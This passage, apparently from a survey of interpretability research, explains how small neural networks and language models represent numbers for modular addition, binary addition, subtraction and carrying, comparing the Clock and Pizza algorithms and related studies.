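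After identifying the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues tracked them through training. They computed the loss with only those frequencies left in the logits, and again with only those frequencies removed. During the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorized its training pairs and did not use the circles. From then until about epoch 9,400, it relied on the circles more and more, although its performance on new pairs hardly changed. Its accuracy on new pairs jumped only in the last stage of this gradual change, when weight decay removed the memorized answers.

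All this is strong evidence about what the MLP outputs, but weaker evidence about where the multiplication happens. Two of the four heads varied roughly like products of waves, which suggests that it happens in the attention step. But ReLU neurons can also turn a sum of two waves into something close to a product, so the products in the MLP's output could come from either the attention step or the MLP itself.

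### Adding angles and adding vectors

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, tested what happens when attention cannot multiply. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with constant attention, which always weights a and b equally and so can only add their vectors. They concluded that the two kinds of network use different methods, Clock and Pizza.

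A clock face shows the difference, since 9 + 5 gives 2 on it and each hour spans 30 degrees. The number 9 is at 270°, where the cosine and sine are (0, −1), and 5 is at 150°, where they are (−0.87, 0.5).

Clock adds the angles. The total is 420°, which is 60° after a full turn, and 60° is the position of 2. A network has only coordinates to work with, so it needs the identities for the cosine and the sine of a sum:

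0 · (−0.87) − (−1) · 0.5 = 0.5

(−1) · (−0.87) + 0 · 0.5 = 0.87

The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60°. Every term multiplies a coordinate of 9 by a coordinate of 5, so Clock needs multiplication.

Pizza adds the vectors. The sum of (0, −1) and (−0.87, 0.5) is (−0.87, −0.5), an arrow of length 1 that points to 210°. In general

cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2)

and the sines add up in the same way, with sin(w(a + b)/2) as the last factor. The arrow lies along half the total angle, and its length depends on a − b.

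Half the angle does not yet identify the answer. On the clock face 1 + 1 also gives 2, but its arrow points to 30°, exactly opposite to 210°. The arrows for all pairs that give 2 lie on this one line through the centre, so each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, like slices of a pizza. Doubling the angle brings both slices to 60°. ReLU neurons can do this approximately, because

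|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

and |x| is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For 9 + 5, the difference |−0.87| − |−0.5| is 0.37, and the same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives 0.71. The point (0.37, 0.71) is at about 63°, so 2 is still the nearest answer.

Unlike Clock, Pizza has a signal whose strength varies from pair to pair. All four of these pairs give 2:

| Pair | Length with Clock | Length with Pizza |
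|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 + 6 | 1 | 1.73 |
| 9 + 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other on the circle, so their vectors cancel. The vectors for 11 and 5 also cancel, so Pizza cannot use this circle to distinguish 10 + 4, which should give 2, from 11 + 5, which should give 4. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the vectors of nearly opposite numbers have a very short sum. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on the others.

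### Two measures and an adjustable attention step

Zhong and colleagues based two measures on these differences. The first, gradient symmetricity, compares the gradients of a logit with respect to the two embeddings. Each gradient is the direction in which a small change to that embedding raises the logit fastest. The measure is the average cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 if they always point the same way. In Pizza, the logit depends on the embeddings only through their sum, so the gradients for a and b are the same. In Clock, the gradient for a contains the coordinates of b and vice versa, so the gradients generally differ.

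Distance irrelevance is computed from the logits of correct answers only. It is the variation in these logits among pairs with the same a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by the variation over all pairs. A value near 0 means that a − b largely determines the correct answer's logit, as expected for Pizza. Zhong and colleagues typically found values below 0.4 for Pizza and above 0.4 for Clock.

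| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attention | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary attention | 0.33 | 0.85 |

They also restricted the embeddings to one circle or three. With constant attention, one circle gave 32.8% accuracy overall, with accuracy falling to zero at particular values of a − b, and three circles gave 91.4%. With ordinary attention, accuracy on a single circle did not depend on a − b, and three circles gave 100%.

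To see what determines which method a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with a mixture of learned and constant attention, varying the share of learned attention (the "attention rate") from 0 to 1. Networks with a low rate mostly learned Pizza and those with a high rate mostly learned Clock, with a fairly sharp transition in between. Wider networks needed a higher rate to learn Clock. Zhong and colleagues think this is because extra width strengthens the linear layers more than it strengthens attention. Networks near the transition may use Clock on some circles and Pizza on others.

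These results apply to only some of the networks that learn modular addition. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy passed the test for circular embeddings, and among networks with two to four layers, 6% to 12% did. The test is strict (the four leading components of the embedding must together be at least 99.5% pure waves), so some of the networks that failed may have imperfectly circular embeddings. Others had embeddings along a line or on looping curves in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain these.

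### How the MLP doubles an angle

By running the MLP on every input, Zhong and colleagues established that it doubles the angle, but not how its hundreds of neurons do this together. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how from the weights of networks with constant attention and a modulus of 59. In their main network, nearly every neuron had one dominant frequency and an output phase almost exactly twice its input phase. The neurons' phases covered the circle fairly evenly.

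Now imagine a neuron for every possible phase φ. The sum over neurons becomes an integral over one full turn, which has an exact value:

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

The ReLU factor is the neuron's activity, which depends on half the total angle, and the other factor is its weight towards answer c. The result depends on the whole angle. The ⅔ is π times 2/(3π), the coefficient of the doubled wave in ReLU's Fourier series. The integral leaves out Pizza's length factor, which is the same for all neurons of a given frequency.

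A real network has a finite number of neurons per frequency, so it approximates the integral by adding up rectangles under the curve. Each neuron contributes one rectangle. The neuron's phase determines where the network samples the curve, and the size of the neuron's weights determines the rectangle's width.

Yip and colleagues used this picture to bound the layer's error without running it on all 3,481 pairs. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so within a rectangle the curve cannot differ from the sampled height by more than twice the distance from the sample. They added up these worst cases, plus an allowance for output phases that are not exactly double. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of neurons, and the bound holds for every pair and every candidate answer.

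For the four frequencies of the main network, the guaranteed upper bound on the relative error was between 0.48 and 0.70. The actual error, measured by trying every input, was between 0.03 and 0.05. A bound below 1 means that the integral explains part of what the layer does, but the bound is 10 to 16 times the actual error, partly because it ignores errors that cancel between neighbouring rectangles. It also covers only how closely the layer follows the integral, and doesn't prove that the network gets every sum right.

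This description holds for most networks of this kind. In 100 of 151 networks with different random starts, every neuron had the same dominant frequency at its input and output. In those 100, the actual errors were below 0.1 for 82% of the circles.

Constant attention should produce logits that vary with a − b, but the main network's logits did not seem to fit this prediction at first. The Clock formula accounted for 98% of their variance and the Pizza formula for only 86%. Each formula accounts for 8/π², or 81%, of the variance of the other, so the Pizza formula's 86% was close to what it would reach on pure Clock logits.

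Yip and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a weaker wave in most neurons, at twice the dominant frequency. It adds a multiple of

−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c))

to the logits. When a and b are opposite, cos(w(a − b)) is −1 and this term favours the right answer, just where Pizza's own signal vanishes. When a and b are equal, it reduces a signal that is already strong. If its size is 0.42 times that of the main term, the overall strength stays between 0.42 and 0.72 for all pairs, instead of running from 0 to 1.

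The same term can be written as −½cos(w(2a − c)) − ½cos(w(2b − c)), so it lowers the logits of 2a and 2b. He and colleagues derived false peaks at these two values for squaring neurons that use the same weights for both addends. Zhong and colleagues had already seen the extra circles that produce this term, but judged them unimportant because the main circles alone gave 99.7% accuracy (elsewhere they report 91.4% for three circles). Both findings can be right, because a term can change the size of the logits a lot without often changing which one is highest.

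### One algorithm or several?

Clock and Pizza matter beyond modular addition because they bear on the universality hypothesis, the idea that similar networks trained on similar data arrive at similar solutions. If two small transformers can learn modular addition by different methods, the methods inside a large model may be hard to catalogue. But McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm.

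They model that algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a few remainders can determine a number. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Modulo 66, a neuron with frequency 11 has a period of exactly 6, so it responds identically to all numbers with the same remainder when divided by 6. Modulo 67, the period is about 6.09, so those numbers are only near one another on the neuron's circle. McCracken and colleagues call a set of numbers that are close together on this circle an approximate coset, and prove that a first-layer ReLU neuron with a single frequency is active only on such a set. Neurons at different frequencies each narrow down the answer, and the logits combine their outputs.

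They also prove how many frequencies this takes if the frequencies are random and weighted equally. For a modulus of 113, six frequencies give a 95% chance that every wrong answer scores more than 0.6 below the right one. A modulus ten times larger needs only two more. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew with the logarithm of the modulus, except in networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs, which learn about half as many frequencies as there are numbers. Adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduced this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why.

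Their measurements also bear on Clock. They fitted the pre-activation of each first-layer neuron with a wave in a plus a wave in b, both of the same frequency. The fits were very good in MLPs and in transformers with either kind of attention, and replacing the neurons with the fits usually left accuracy unchanged. A wave in a plus a wave in b contains no products. If nothing else reaches the neurons after the attention step, ReLU has to do the multiplying even in the networks that Zhong and colleagues classed as Clock. (Nanda and colleagues had described neurons by products of waves, but they were fitting the neurons' activity after ReLU.)

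Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, take the argument further and conclude that Clock does not arise naturally. They consider all the neurons of one frequency together, each with the pre-activation

cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

If φ₁ and φ₂ are equal in every neuron, the pre-activations depend only on the sum of the two vectors, and over all pairs they fill a disc, as in Pizza. If the phases are independent, the pre-activations encode the two positions separately and form a torus, the surface of a ring, which needs four dimensions here.

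Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four designs. Two were transformers, one with constant attention and one with learned attention. The other two were MLPs, one taking the sum of the two embeddings and the other taking them concatenated. For each neuron, they recorded the pair of numbers (a, b) that activated it most. In both transformers, a was usually close to b, a sign that the phases are nearly equal. By their measure of the distance between distributions, the two transformers were 0.034 apart and the two MLPs were 0.289 apart. They also examined a Clock network published by Zhong and colleagues. Within one of its frequencies, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, so its pre-activations formed a disc too.

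The MLP with side-by-side embeddings has no attention, yet it had low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance, which would make it Clock by Zhong and colleagues' criteria. So neither measure can show that a network multiplies before its neurons act. Independent phases explain the MLP's scores, since averaging over them removes the dependence on a − b. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports such phases in networks with separate weights for each addend. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) also gave each addend its own weights, in networks without attention, and did not find Pizza under any learning rule that led to grokking.

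But the claim that "Clock does not arise naturally" is too strong. The theorem about discs and tori assumes neurons without products, so it cannot rule products out. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found some first-layer neurons with a term in a + b, but only in the transformers with learned attention, where they describe attention as a weak nonlinearity. Gradient symmetricity still differed strongly between the two transformers. If the network with ordinary attention works like Pizza, it is unclear why its accuracy on a single circle did not depend on a − b.

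*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines an image generator that receives pictures of two numbers, a and b, and draws their sum. Its attention step contains separate waves in a and b, and its MLP contains products of those waves even before the activation function.

A direct test would fix a trained Clock network's attention at the average pattern, without retraining, and keep one circle at a time. If ReLU does the multiplying, the network should still work for most pairs and fail for opposite ones, whereas if attention does it, the network should fail for many more pairs. McCracken and colleagues' replacement of neurons comes close to this test, but they report overall accuracy, which can stay at 100% with several circles together even when each circle fails for some pairs.

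Such a test would not settle the whole disagreement, because part of it is about what counts as the same algorithm. McCracken and colleagues compare Clock and Pizza to two programs that carry out the same search with different data structures. The comparison is reasonable, and at that level one algorithm does seem to cover most of the networks they examined. But the difference between adding angles and adding vectors matters for predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong.

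### How far such an analysis reaches

Researchers can run small networks of this kind on every possible input. When Nanda and colleagues replace the logits with five fitted cosines and the loss falls, the test therefore covers every problem the network could be given. Together with the ablations, this establishes that a particular trained network depends on particular waves, and that those waves are enough to produce its answers.

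It does not establish that the explanation is the only one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested this on networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough for every candidate explanation to be listed. In every case, several circuits reproduced the behaviour, and more than one algorithm passed the usual intervention tests. Research on modular addition has produced similar results. Yip and colleagues found that a network built to be Pizza had logits closer to the Clock formula, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found Pizza's disc inside a network that others had classed as Clock.

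Some of what an analysis finds, such as how many neurons share the work of addition, also reflects the training method at least as much as the task. Sager and colleagues trained networks with 256 neurons in the first hidden layer to add modulo 31. With the common optimizer Adam, the weights leading out of that layer were as concentrated as if about 154 neurons shared the work equally. When they rescaled the training signal to be equally strong for every neuron, the figure rose to 254. The networks still used the same waves, and test accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 97.6%.

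It is also unclear how well the approach scales. Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis took a lot of manual work on a network with one task and one circuit, and that larger models have many more circuits for much harder tasks.

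## Ordinary addition and subtraction in small networks

Ordinary addition does not wrap around, so the task has no built-in period, but writing the sum in digits can introduce one. The last decimal digit repeats each time the sum increases by ten, and the last binary digit each time it increases by two. A network that outputs digits therefore has to compute periodic functions of the sum, even if it represents the sum as a plain quantity.

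### A binary adder with 422 weights and biases

In *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition*, Casey Primozic analyzes a network that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 255. The network receives each number as eight binary digits, or bits, with −1 standing for 0 and +1 for 1, and outputs the sum in the same form. Sums above 255 wrap around, so 255 + 1 gives 0.

Electronic adders add binary numbers with logic gates, which work on one pair of bits at a time and pass a carry to the next pair. Primozic expected the network to learn something similar and thought it might need at least eight layers, because in 11111111 + 00000001 the carry has to pass through every position. But three layers of 12, 10 and 8 neurons were enough.

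The weights of the first layer show why. One neuron has these, from the lowest bit to the highest:

- first number: 0, −0.027, −0.052, −0.125, −0.25, −0.5, −1, 0
- second number: 0, −0.027, −0.051, −0.125, −0.25, −0.5, 1, 0

Apart from the zeros at the ends, the weights roughly double from one bit to the next, as the bits' values do. The resistors in a digital-to-analog converter, a circuit that turns bits into a voltage, double in the same way. Since the weights are nearly the same for both numbers, the neuron converts both from bits into quantities and adds them in a single linear step.

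For example, suppose the inputs are 6 and 7, with four bits each and weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. The bits of 6 (0110) contribute −8 + 4 + 2 − 1 = −3 and the bits of 7 (0111) contribute −1, so the total is −4. The total is always 2s − 30, where s is the sum, so any other two 4-bit numbers that add up to 13 also give −4, and the neuron doesn't have to carry.

The network still has to turn the quantity 13 back into the bits 1101. As numbers count upwards, the lowest bit repeats with period 2, the next with period 4, and the two after that with periods 8 and 16. Each bit is 0 in the first half of its period and 1 in the second half, so one can read it from the sign of a wave with the same period T:

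| Bit of 13 | Period T | −sin(2π(13 + ½)/T) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ones | 2 | 1.00 | 1 |
| twos | 4 | −0.71 | 0 |
| fours | 8 | 0.92 | 1 |
| eights | 16 | 0.83 | 1 |

(The extra ½ makes the wave cross zero between whole numbers.)

The first layer's activation function, called Ameo, produces waves of this kind. *Logic Through the Lens of Neural Networks*, also by Primozic, explains that it was originally meant for logic. A single neuron whose activation function only rises, such as tanh, cannot compute whether exactly one of two bits is 1, because its output would have to rise and then fall. A single neuron with Ameo can, because Ameo changes direction twice, crosses zero three times and levels off at both ends. It looks like a short piece of a flattened sine wave. The adder used it less for logic than to produce waves in the sum. Three of the neurons Primozic plotted had periods of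 4, 8 and 32.

Ameo is not periodic, but the weights listed above compensate by fitting a wave with a period of 128. The highest bit of each number is worth 128, a full period, so the neuron's output need not depend on it. The remaining bits of the two numbers add up to at most 254, which is less than two periods. The next bit down is worth 64, or half a period. Moving half a period forwards or backwards leads to the same point on the wave, which would explain why that bit can have a weight of −1 for one number and 1 for the other.

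The later layers, which use tanh, mostly combine these waves and push them towards −1 and 1. The highest bits need the most amplification. A sine wave with period 256 is only 0.012 next to the point where the bit switches, and raising that to 0.84 takes a weight of about 100 before the tanh.

Primozic also retrained the network with an ordinary sine in the first layer. The network worked in much the same way, but its weights were now fractions of π, as expected. Changing a bit from −1 to 1 changes the pre-activation by twice the weight, so a wave of period T needs a weight of π/T for the lowest bit, 2π/T for the next, and so on.

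For some output bits, no first-layer neuron had the right wave, and the later layers put one together from several. In the sine version, one of these combinations was

−sin(x/2) + sin(x/4) − sin(x/6)

which Primozic compared with sin(x/2 + π). That target is the same as −sin(x/2), so the other two terms are the error. They nearly cancel at first, and together stay below 0.23 up to x = 2π, but at x = 6π they reach −1. Primozic did not know whether the resemblance was a coincidence.

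The weights are tidy partly because Primozic repeatedly rounded those close to values such as 0, 0.25 and 1 during training, and let the network adjust in between. But the doubling also appears in weights that are not round, such as 0.367, 0.730 and 1.456 in another neuron. At this small size, whether training found a perfect solution depended on the starting weights, and Primozic acknowledged that the network's method might be a fluke of the architecture or the task. The network's use of waves is also less surprising because it started with a wave-shaped activation function.

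The check for perfect accuracy covered 32,385 of the 65,536 ordered pairs of inputs. The figure 32,385 is the number of ways to choose two different numbers out of 255, so the check probably left out doubles such as 7 + 7 and tried the other pairs in only one order. The order could matter because the network has separate weights for the two numbers.

This network adds using a linear representation, then produces the answer using periodic ones. Huang and Li's sine neurons also sum all their inputs before mapping the total onto a circle.

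### When the sum stays a plain quantity

A network can also write digits without waves. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* describes a transformer with every weight set by hand. Its attention step weights each digit ten times as heavily as the one after it, so the weighted digits add up to the whole number. One coordinate holds the sum of the two numbers minus the digits the network has already written.

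To choose the next digit, the network divides what is left by the current place value and compares the result with each candidate digit plus ½. If 7.8 is left, the digit 7 is 0.3 away (from 7.5) and the digit 8 is 0.7 away (from 8.5), so the network writes 7. ReLU neurons compute these distances, and the negative distance serves as the logit. (The last digit needs slightly different treatment.)

Representing numbers on a straight line requires precision, and this network requires an extreme amount. Its single coordinate has to be accurate to 11 decimal digits, while the usual 32-bit numbers hold about seven, so the network runs on 64-bit numbers. Its author doubts that training could find this solution, partly because the very large logits would make training unstable and partly because almost nobody trains at that precision.

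Turcu and Fatehi (2024), in *Computational journey from numerical cognition to arithmetic ability*, gave recurrent networks a task that other researchers had used to test whether honeybees can add. The model receives a and b as plain quantities. Those inputs are then removed, and the model has to choose which of two new numbers equals a + b. One recurrent network processes a and b and passes a single number to another, which makes the choice, so any information about the sum has to be stored as a position on a line.

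The units have a ceiling, as biological neurons do. In a network with N units, each unit's activation function is

tanh(Nx/200) · 200/N

This stays close to x while x is small but never exceeds 200/N. At half that ceiling, it is already 8% too low.

These networks did well on new problems from the same regions as the training data, but much worse outside those regions. The tests outside them covered pairs of numbers that had each occurred in training but never together, pairs with one unfamiliar number, and pairs with two unfamiliar numbers. Larger networks did worse on these tests. Training the intermediate number to equal a + b helped, but even the best network trained that way could not add accurately in the test regions. Networks trained only to choose could do so without a clear sum, and the best of them used a different mechanism.

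Turcu and Fatehi give two reasons for the failures. The networks do not learn the operation itself, and a bounded activation function cannot represent arbitrarily large numbers. The first reason seems to matter more in their tests, because they had set the upper bound high enough for numbers well outside their data, and the networks made errors on small numbers too. They also mention that networks with ReLU, which has no upper bound, performed similarly. Networks with no activation function learned to add and generalized very well, as did the plain linear layer tested by Trask and colleagues. However, the activity in such networks has to grow without limit as the numbers grow.

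### A subtraction network that folds its table

A network can also represent numbers on both a line and circles. One researcher trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons to subtract one whole number between 0 and 99 from another, which gives 10,000 possible problems. Each number has its own token. Given "46−16=", the network should output a plus sign and then 30.

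It has to choose the sign first. The logit for the plus sign is about 20 whenever a is larger than b, and falls in a straight line as b gets further ahead. The logit for the minus sign is near 0 while a is larger, and then rises. Both slopes come from neurons whose pre-activation is close to

c₁(a − b) + c₂

In one neuron, the input to the ReLU is c₁(a − b) + c₂, with c₁ = −0.024 and c₂ = 0.126. When a is much larger than b, this input is negative and the ReLU outputs zero. When b is larger, the input is positive and grows with b − a. The neuron's output has a kink at a − b = 5.25, while the logits, which combine many neurons, have a kink at about a = b.

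The network predicts plus by default, with a baseline logit of 18.6 for plus and 6.21 for minus, and its ReLU neurons switch the prediction to minus when b is larger than a. The task doesn't require this nonlinearity, since a plus logit of a − b + ½ and a minus logit of 0 would give the right sign every time.

Of the 512 neurons, 270 have a slope c₁ greater than 0.001 in absolute value. Setting the outputs of those neurons to zero cut accuracy on the sign from 98.5% to 12.7%, while setting the other 242 to zero left it at 98.53%. The 12.7% is hard to interpret because a network with no information about a and b can get the sign right on 50.5% of problems by always writing a plus. This network's accuracy fell to exactly that level when the researcher removed the embeddings of a and b but kept the biases. Zeroing the 270 neurons did more damage than that, so it must also have removed a constant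 part of their output that the network relies on. The better evidence is that accuracy on the sign was still 97.93% when the researcher replaced every neuron's pre-activation with a straight-line formula.

After the network writes the sign, its attention step uses it to sort the two numbers by size. One head attends to the larger number and another to the smaller, regardless of their order in the problem. The other two heads contribute little. Replacing the attention pattern with an idealized version of this rule slightly lowered the loss, from 0.0181 to 0.0168.

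The MLP therefore receives the same input for 33 − 10 and 10 − 33. On a square table of problems, with a along one side and b along the other, this amounts to folding the table along the line a = b, and the network uses the same calculation for both halves.

This calculation uses circles. If a is at least as large as b, the pre-activation of a neuron is close to

m(a − b) + c + A₁cos(2πfa + φ₁) + A₂cos(2πfb + φ₂)

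where m, c, the amplitudes and the phases differ between neurons, and f is 0.33, 0.39 or 0.48. The periods are about 3.0, 2.6 and 2.1, which have no obvious connection with decimal notation. Fu and colleagues' addition models also learned periods that the task does not dictate.

Periods this short separate neighbouring answers very well. If each candidate answer c scores the sum of cos(2πf(a − b − c)) over the three frequencies, the right answer scores 3 and its neighbours score −2.24. The next-highest score is 2.23, at a distance of 46 from the right answer, so even a rough estimate of the answer's size is enough to rule it out. The network has such an estimate, because the weights from its neurons to its logits also contain a slow wave with a period of 100, which the researcher links to the linear part of the neurons.

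The researcher tested the account by putting formulas in place of parts of the network:

| What the formulas replace | Loss | Accuracy on the size |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0181 | 99.94% |
| Each head's contribution to the neurons | 0.0341 | 99.68% |
| The neurons' pre-activations | 0.0222 | 99.92% |
| The neurons' outputs after ReLU | 2.496 | 19.79% |
| The same outputs, with one term 2π times as strong | 0.091 | 98.79% |

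To test the formula for the pre-activations, the researcher fitted it only to problems with a between 50 and 99 and b between 0 and 49, a quarter of the table. The researcher then used it for the whole table, swapping the two numbers wherever b was larger. The network's accuracy hardly changed, which supports both the formula and the fold.

The formula for each head's contribution needed an extra ingredient. The spectra of these contributions had peaks at the three main frequencies, with weaker side peaks 0.01 away on either side. A product of two waves produces such side peaks:

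cos(2πfn) · cos(2πn/100) = ½cos(2π(f + 0.01)n) + ½cos(2π(f − 0.01)n)

The slow wave on the left changes the amplitude of the fast one across the range of numbers. In (1 + ½cos(2πn/100)) · cos(2πfn), for example, the fast wave's amplitude is three times as large at 0 as at 50. On a circle, the radius would then depend on the number. A peak can also spread simply because the range of numbers has two ends. Without the side peaks in this fit, the loss rose more than tenfold and accuracy dropped substantially.

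Oddly, the formula for the pre-activations has no side peaks, yet does better. This may be because the researcher fitted it to half the range for each number, where a wave of constant strength is a better approximation. But the formula also worked on the rest of the table, so it is unclear whether the network needs the side peaks or whether they only compensate for a weakness in the head-by-head fit.

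The account is weakest after the activation function. There the researcher expected ReLU to turn a sum of two waves into half that sum plus a product,

A₃cos(2πfa + φ₁) · cos(2πfb + φ₂)

as in networks that learn modular addition. With this prediction in place of the neurons' outputs, accuracy fell to 19.79%. Making the product 2π times as strong by hand raised it to 98.79%. The product is evidently the useful part, but the factor of 2π has no derivation, and ReLU does not produce products that strong. For two waves of height 1 and no linear part, the best-fitting A₃ is 16/(3π²), or 0.54, and 2π times that would be 3.4. The boost may simply drown out errors in the other terms, which cancel across neurons in the real network but need not cancel in the approximation.

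The products also contain waves in a + b, which must disappear somewhere because the logits vary only with a − b. The researcher suspected that the neurons' phases make these waves cancel, as in Gromov's construction, but ran out of time to test this. They were about 85% confident in the algorithm overall and called the steps after the activation function hand-wavy.

### The carry as a threshold

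Many small transformers receive and write numbers one decimal digit at a time. This makes addition nonlinear in a new way. The tens digit of 27 + 36 depends on whether 7 + 6 reaches 10. If u is the sum of the two units digits, the carry is 0 for every u up to 9 and 1 from 10 onwards, and no weighted sum of the two digits behaves like that. The whole sum is linear in the two numbers, but its digits are not linear in their digits. Two ReLU neurons would be enough to compute one carry:

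ReLU(u − 9) − ReLU(u − 10)

This gives 4 − 3 = 1 for 7 + 6, and 0 for 7 + 2.

Chains of carries are harder. In 555 + 448 = 1003, the hundreds digits add up to 9, and so do the tens digits, so whether the answer has a fourth digit depends on the units. A transformer that writes the answer from left to right has to determine this before it writes the first digit. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2024) describes a one-layer model that splits addition into parallel streams, one for each digit. The model handled single carries such as 045 + 046 but failed on chains, which are rare, and answered 0901 instead of 1001 to 555 + 446.

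In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained 46 models, nearly all with two or three layers, on numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Long chains of carries are rare in random problems, so they changed digits in part of the training data to make more digit pairs add up to 9. Of the 46 models, 29 made fewer than 10 errors in a million problems.

They propose that these models sort each pair of digits into one of three classes. A pair that adds up to 10 or more produces a carry, a pair that adds up to 8 or less does not, and a pair that adds up to 9 is uncertain. The model resolves an uncertain pair by copying the result of the pair to its right. In 555 + 448, the hundreds and tens are uncertain, but the units add up to 13 and produce a carry, so the tens and then the hundreds do too.

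Quirke and colleagues plotted the outputs of the relevant attention heads along the directions of greatest variation, and the problems formed three separate clusters, one for each class. The arrangement of the clusters differed between heads and models, but there were always three. This representation is neither a line nor a circle. It keeps only the information needed for the carry, so a pair of digits that adds up to 2 is in the same class as a pair that adds up to 7.

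An automated search found all the parts the algorithm needs in each of the 27 accurate models that could add, although different heads played the same role in different models. In a 5-digit model, Quirke and colleagues kept 48 of the 152 nodes (a node is an attention head or an MLP at one token position) and replaced the activity of the others with their averages. The model retained 94% of its accuracy, but none when they kept 48 random nodes instead. In a harsher test, they replaced the other nodes' activity with activity from other problems, and the model retained 62%.

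In four models, patching in activity from a problem that differed only in the deciding carry changed exactly the answer digit that should change, while patching between problems with the same carry left that digit unchanged. Moving the carry signal gradually from its value without a carry to its value with one made the part of the network that combines the carry with the digit sum switch abruptly from one answer to the other, as a threshold should.

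These tests suggest a slightly different order from the algorithm on paper. Each pair's own carry is available early, as a two-valued signal, but the models resolve chains only around the time they write the answer digit. The tests do not show that any single head picks out the digit pair that decides a chain. In models for longer numbers, the source of the carry was hard to locate with probes.

Subtraction has the same structure, with borrowing instead of carrying. A pair of digits requires a borrow if the upper digit is smaller, does not if it is larger, and may require one if the two are equal. Negative answers add a complication, because the lower digits must be subtracted from the upper ones in 325 − 129 = +196, but the upper from the lower in 325 − 329 = −004. The two-digit network solved this by sorting the numbers before its MLP. The models that Quirke and colleagues trained on both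 addition and subtraction compute the digit differences in both directions, often in the same heads that compute the digit sums, and then select the right result.

That selection does not depend on a single direction in the network's activity. Patching in the full state before the final step turned a subtraction answer into the correct addition digit 96% of the time, but changing any one direction never did. The borrow is simpler, because the models use nearly the same direction for it whether the answer is positive or negative. That direction is quite different from the one they use for the carry in addition.

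How a network moves the carry depends partly on training. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares two small transformers that learned two-digit addition, one with ordinary attention and one trained to attend to few positions. The sparse model attended to the two matching digits in its first layer and to the carry in the next, but only in problems that had a carry. The ordinary model got the same answers with attention spread over many positions.

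### A carry on a ring

A carry in the addition of two numbers is either 0 or 1, so a network doesn't need a circle to represent it. Carries in long multiplication can be much larger, and a ring does appear there. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained six-layer transformers to multiply two 4-digit numbers without writing down intermediate steps. Each column of the calculation adds up several products of digits plus the carry from the previous column, and these carries reached 30 in their data.

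The models learned the task only when spaces separated the digits. The best of three models trained with spaces got 89% of problems completely right, compared with 1% for a single model trained without them. Spaces may help because the model can predict each answer digit from the space before it, a position where it has no other digit to represent.

At these positions, the activity for each column formed a ring. After the fourth of the six layers, the points for one middle column lay around the ring in order of their carry, from 0 to 30. Problems with few different carries filled only a short arc. By the last layer, the points were grouped by answer digit instead.

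To see whether the model uses the ring, Satariyan and colleagues patched this position with activity from another problem whose column had the same sum of products but a different carry. For example, if the products add up to 47, a carry of 10 gives a total of 57 and the digit 7, while a carry of 5 gives 52 and the digit 2. For that middle column, patching after the fifth layer made the model write the digit for the other problem's carry in 84% of cases. When they varied the difference between the two carries and averaged over two models, the digit shifted by the right amount in 95% to 100% of cases.

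The shift was only partial for three other columns, and in at least one of them the carry first appeared at the position that predicts the neighbouring digit. Because the two problems in each pair had the same sum of products, patching cannot show whether the position holds the carry alone or the column's total including the carry.

The remaining errors were almost always off by one. A carry that is one too high or too low causes such an error, but these models also learned embeddings that place the digits 0 to 9 on a circle, and a small error in angle on that circle has the same effect.

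## What spectra and probes show about numbers in language models

Researchers can't run a language model on every possible input, as they do with small arithmetic networks, so they usually start by checking which properties of a number they can read from the model's vectors. Some have read out a number's size and others its digits or remainders, often from the same models, and have drawn conflicting conclusions about how those models represent numbers.

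### Size on a logarithmic line

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave Llama 2 and Mistral models addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits, and trained linear probes on the residual stream to recover the addends. The probes' outputs correlated very closely with the true values, but at every layer fewer than half were within 1% of the right number. Probes with a hidden layer of ReLU neurons did no better.

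The two results are consistent because the probes predicted the base-2 logarithm of each number, over a range of nine orders of magnitude. If the numbers of each length in digits are spread evenly, a probe can account for 99% of the variation in the logarithm by giving one fixed output for each length. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the predictions reflected little more than length and fell into flat bands, one for each length.

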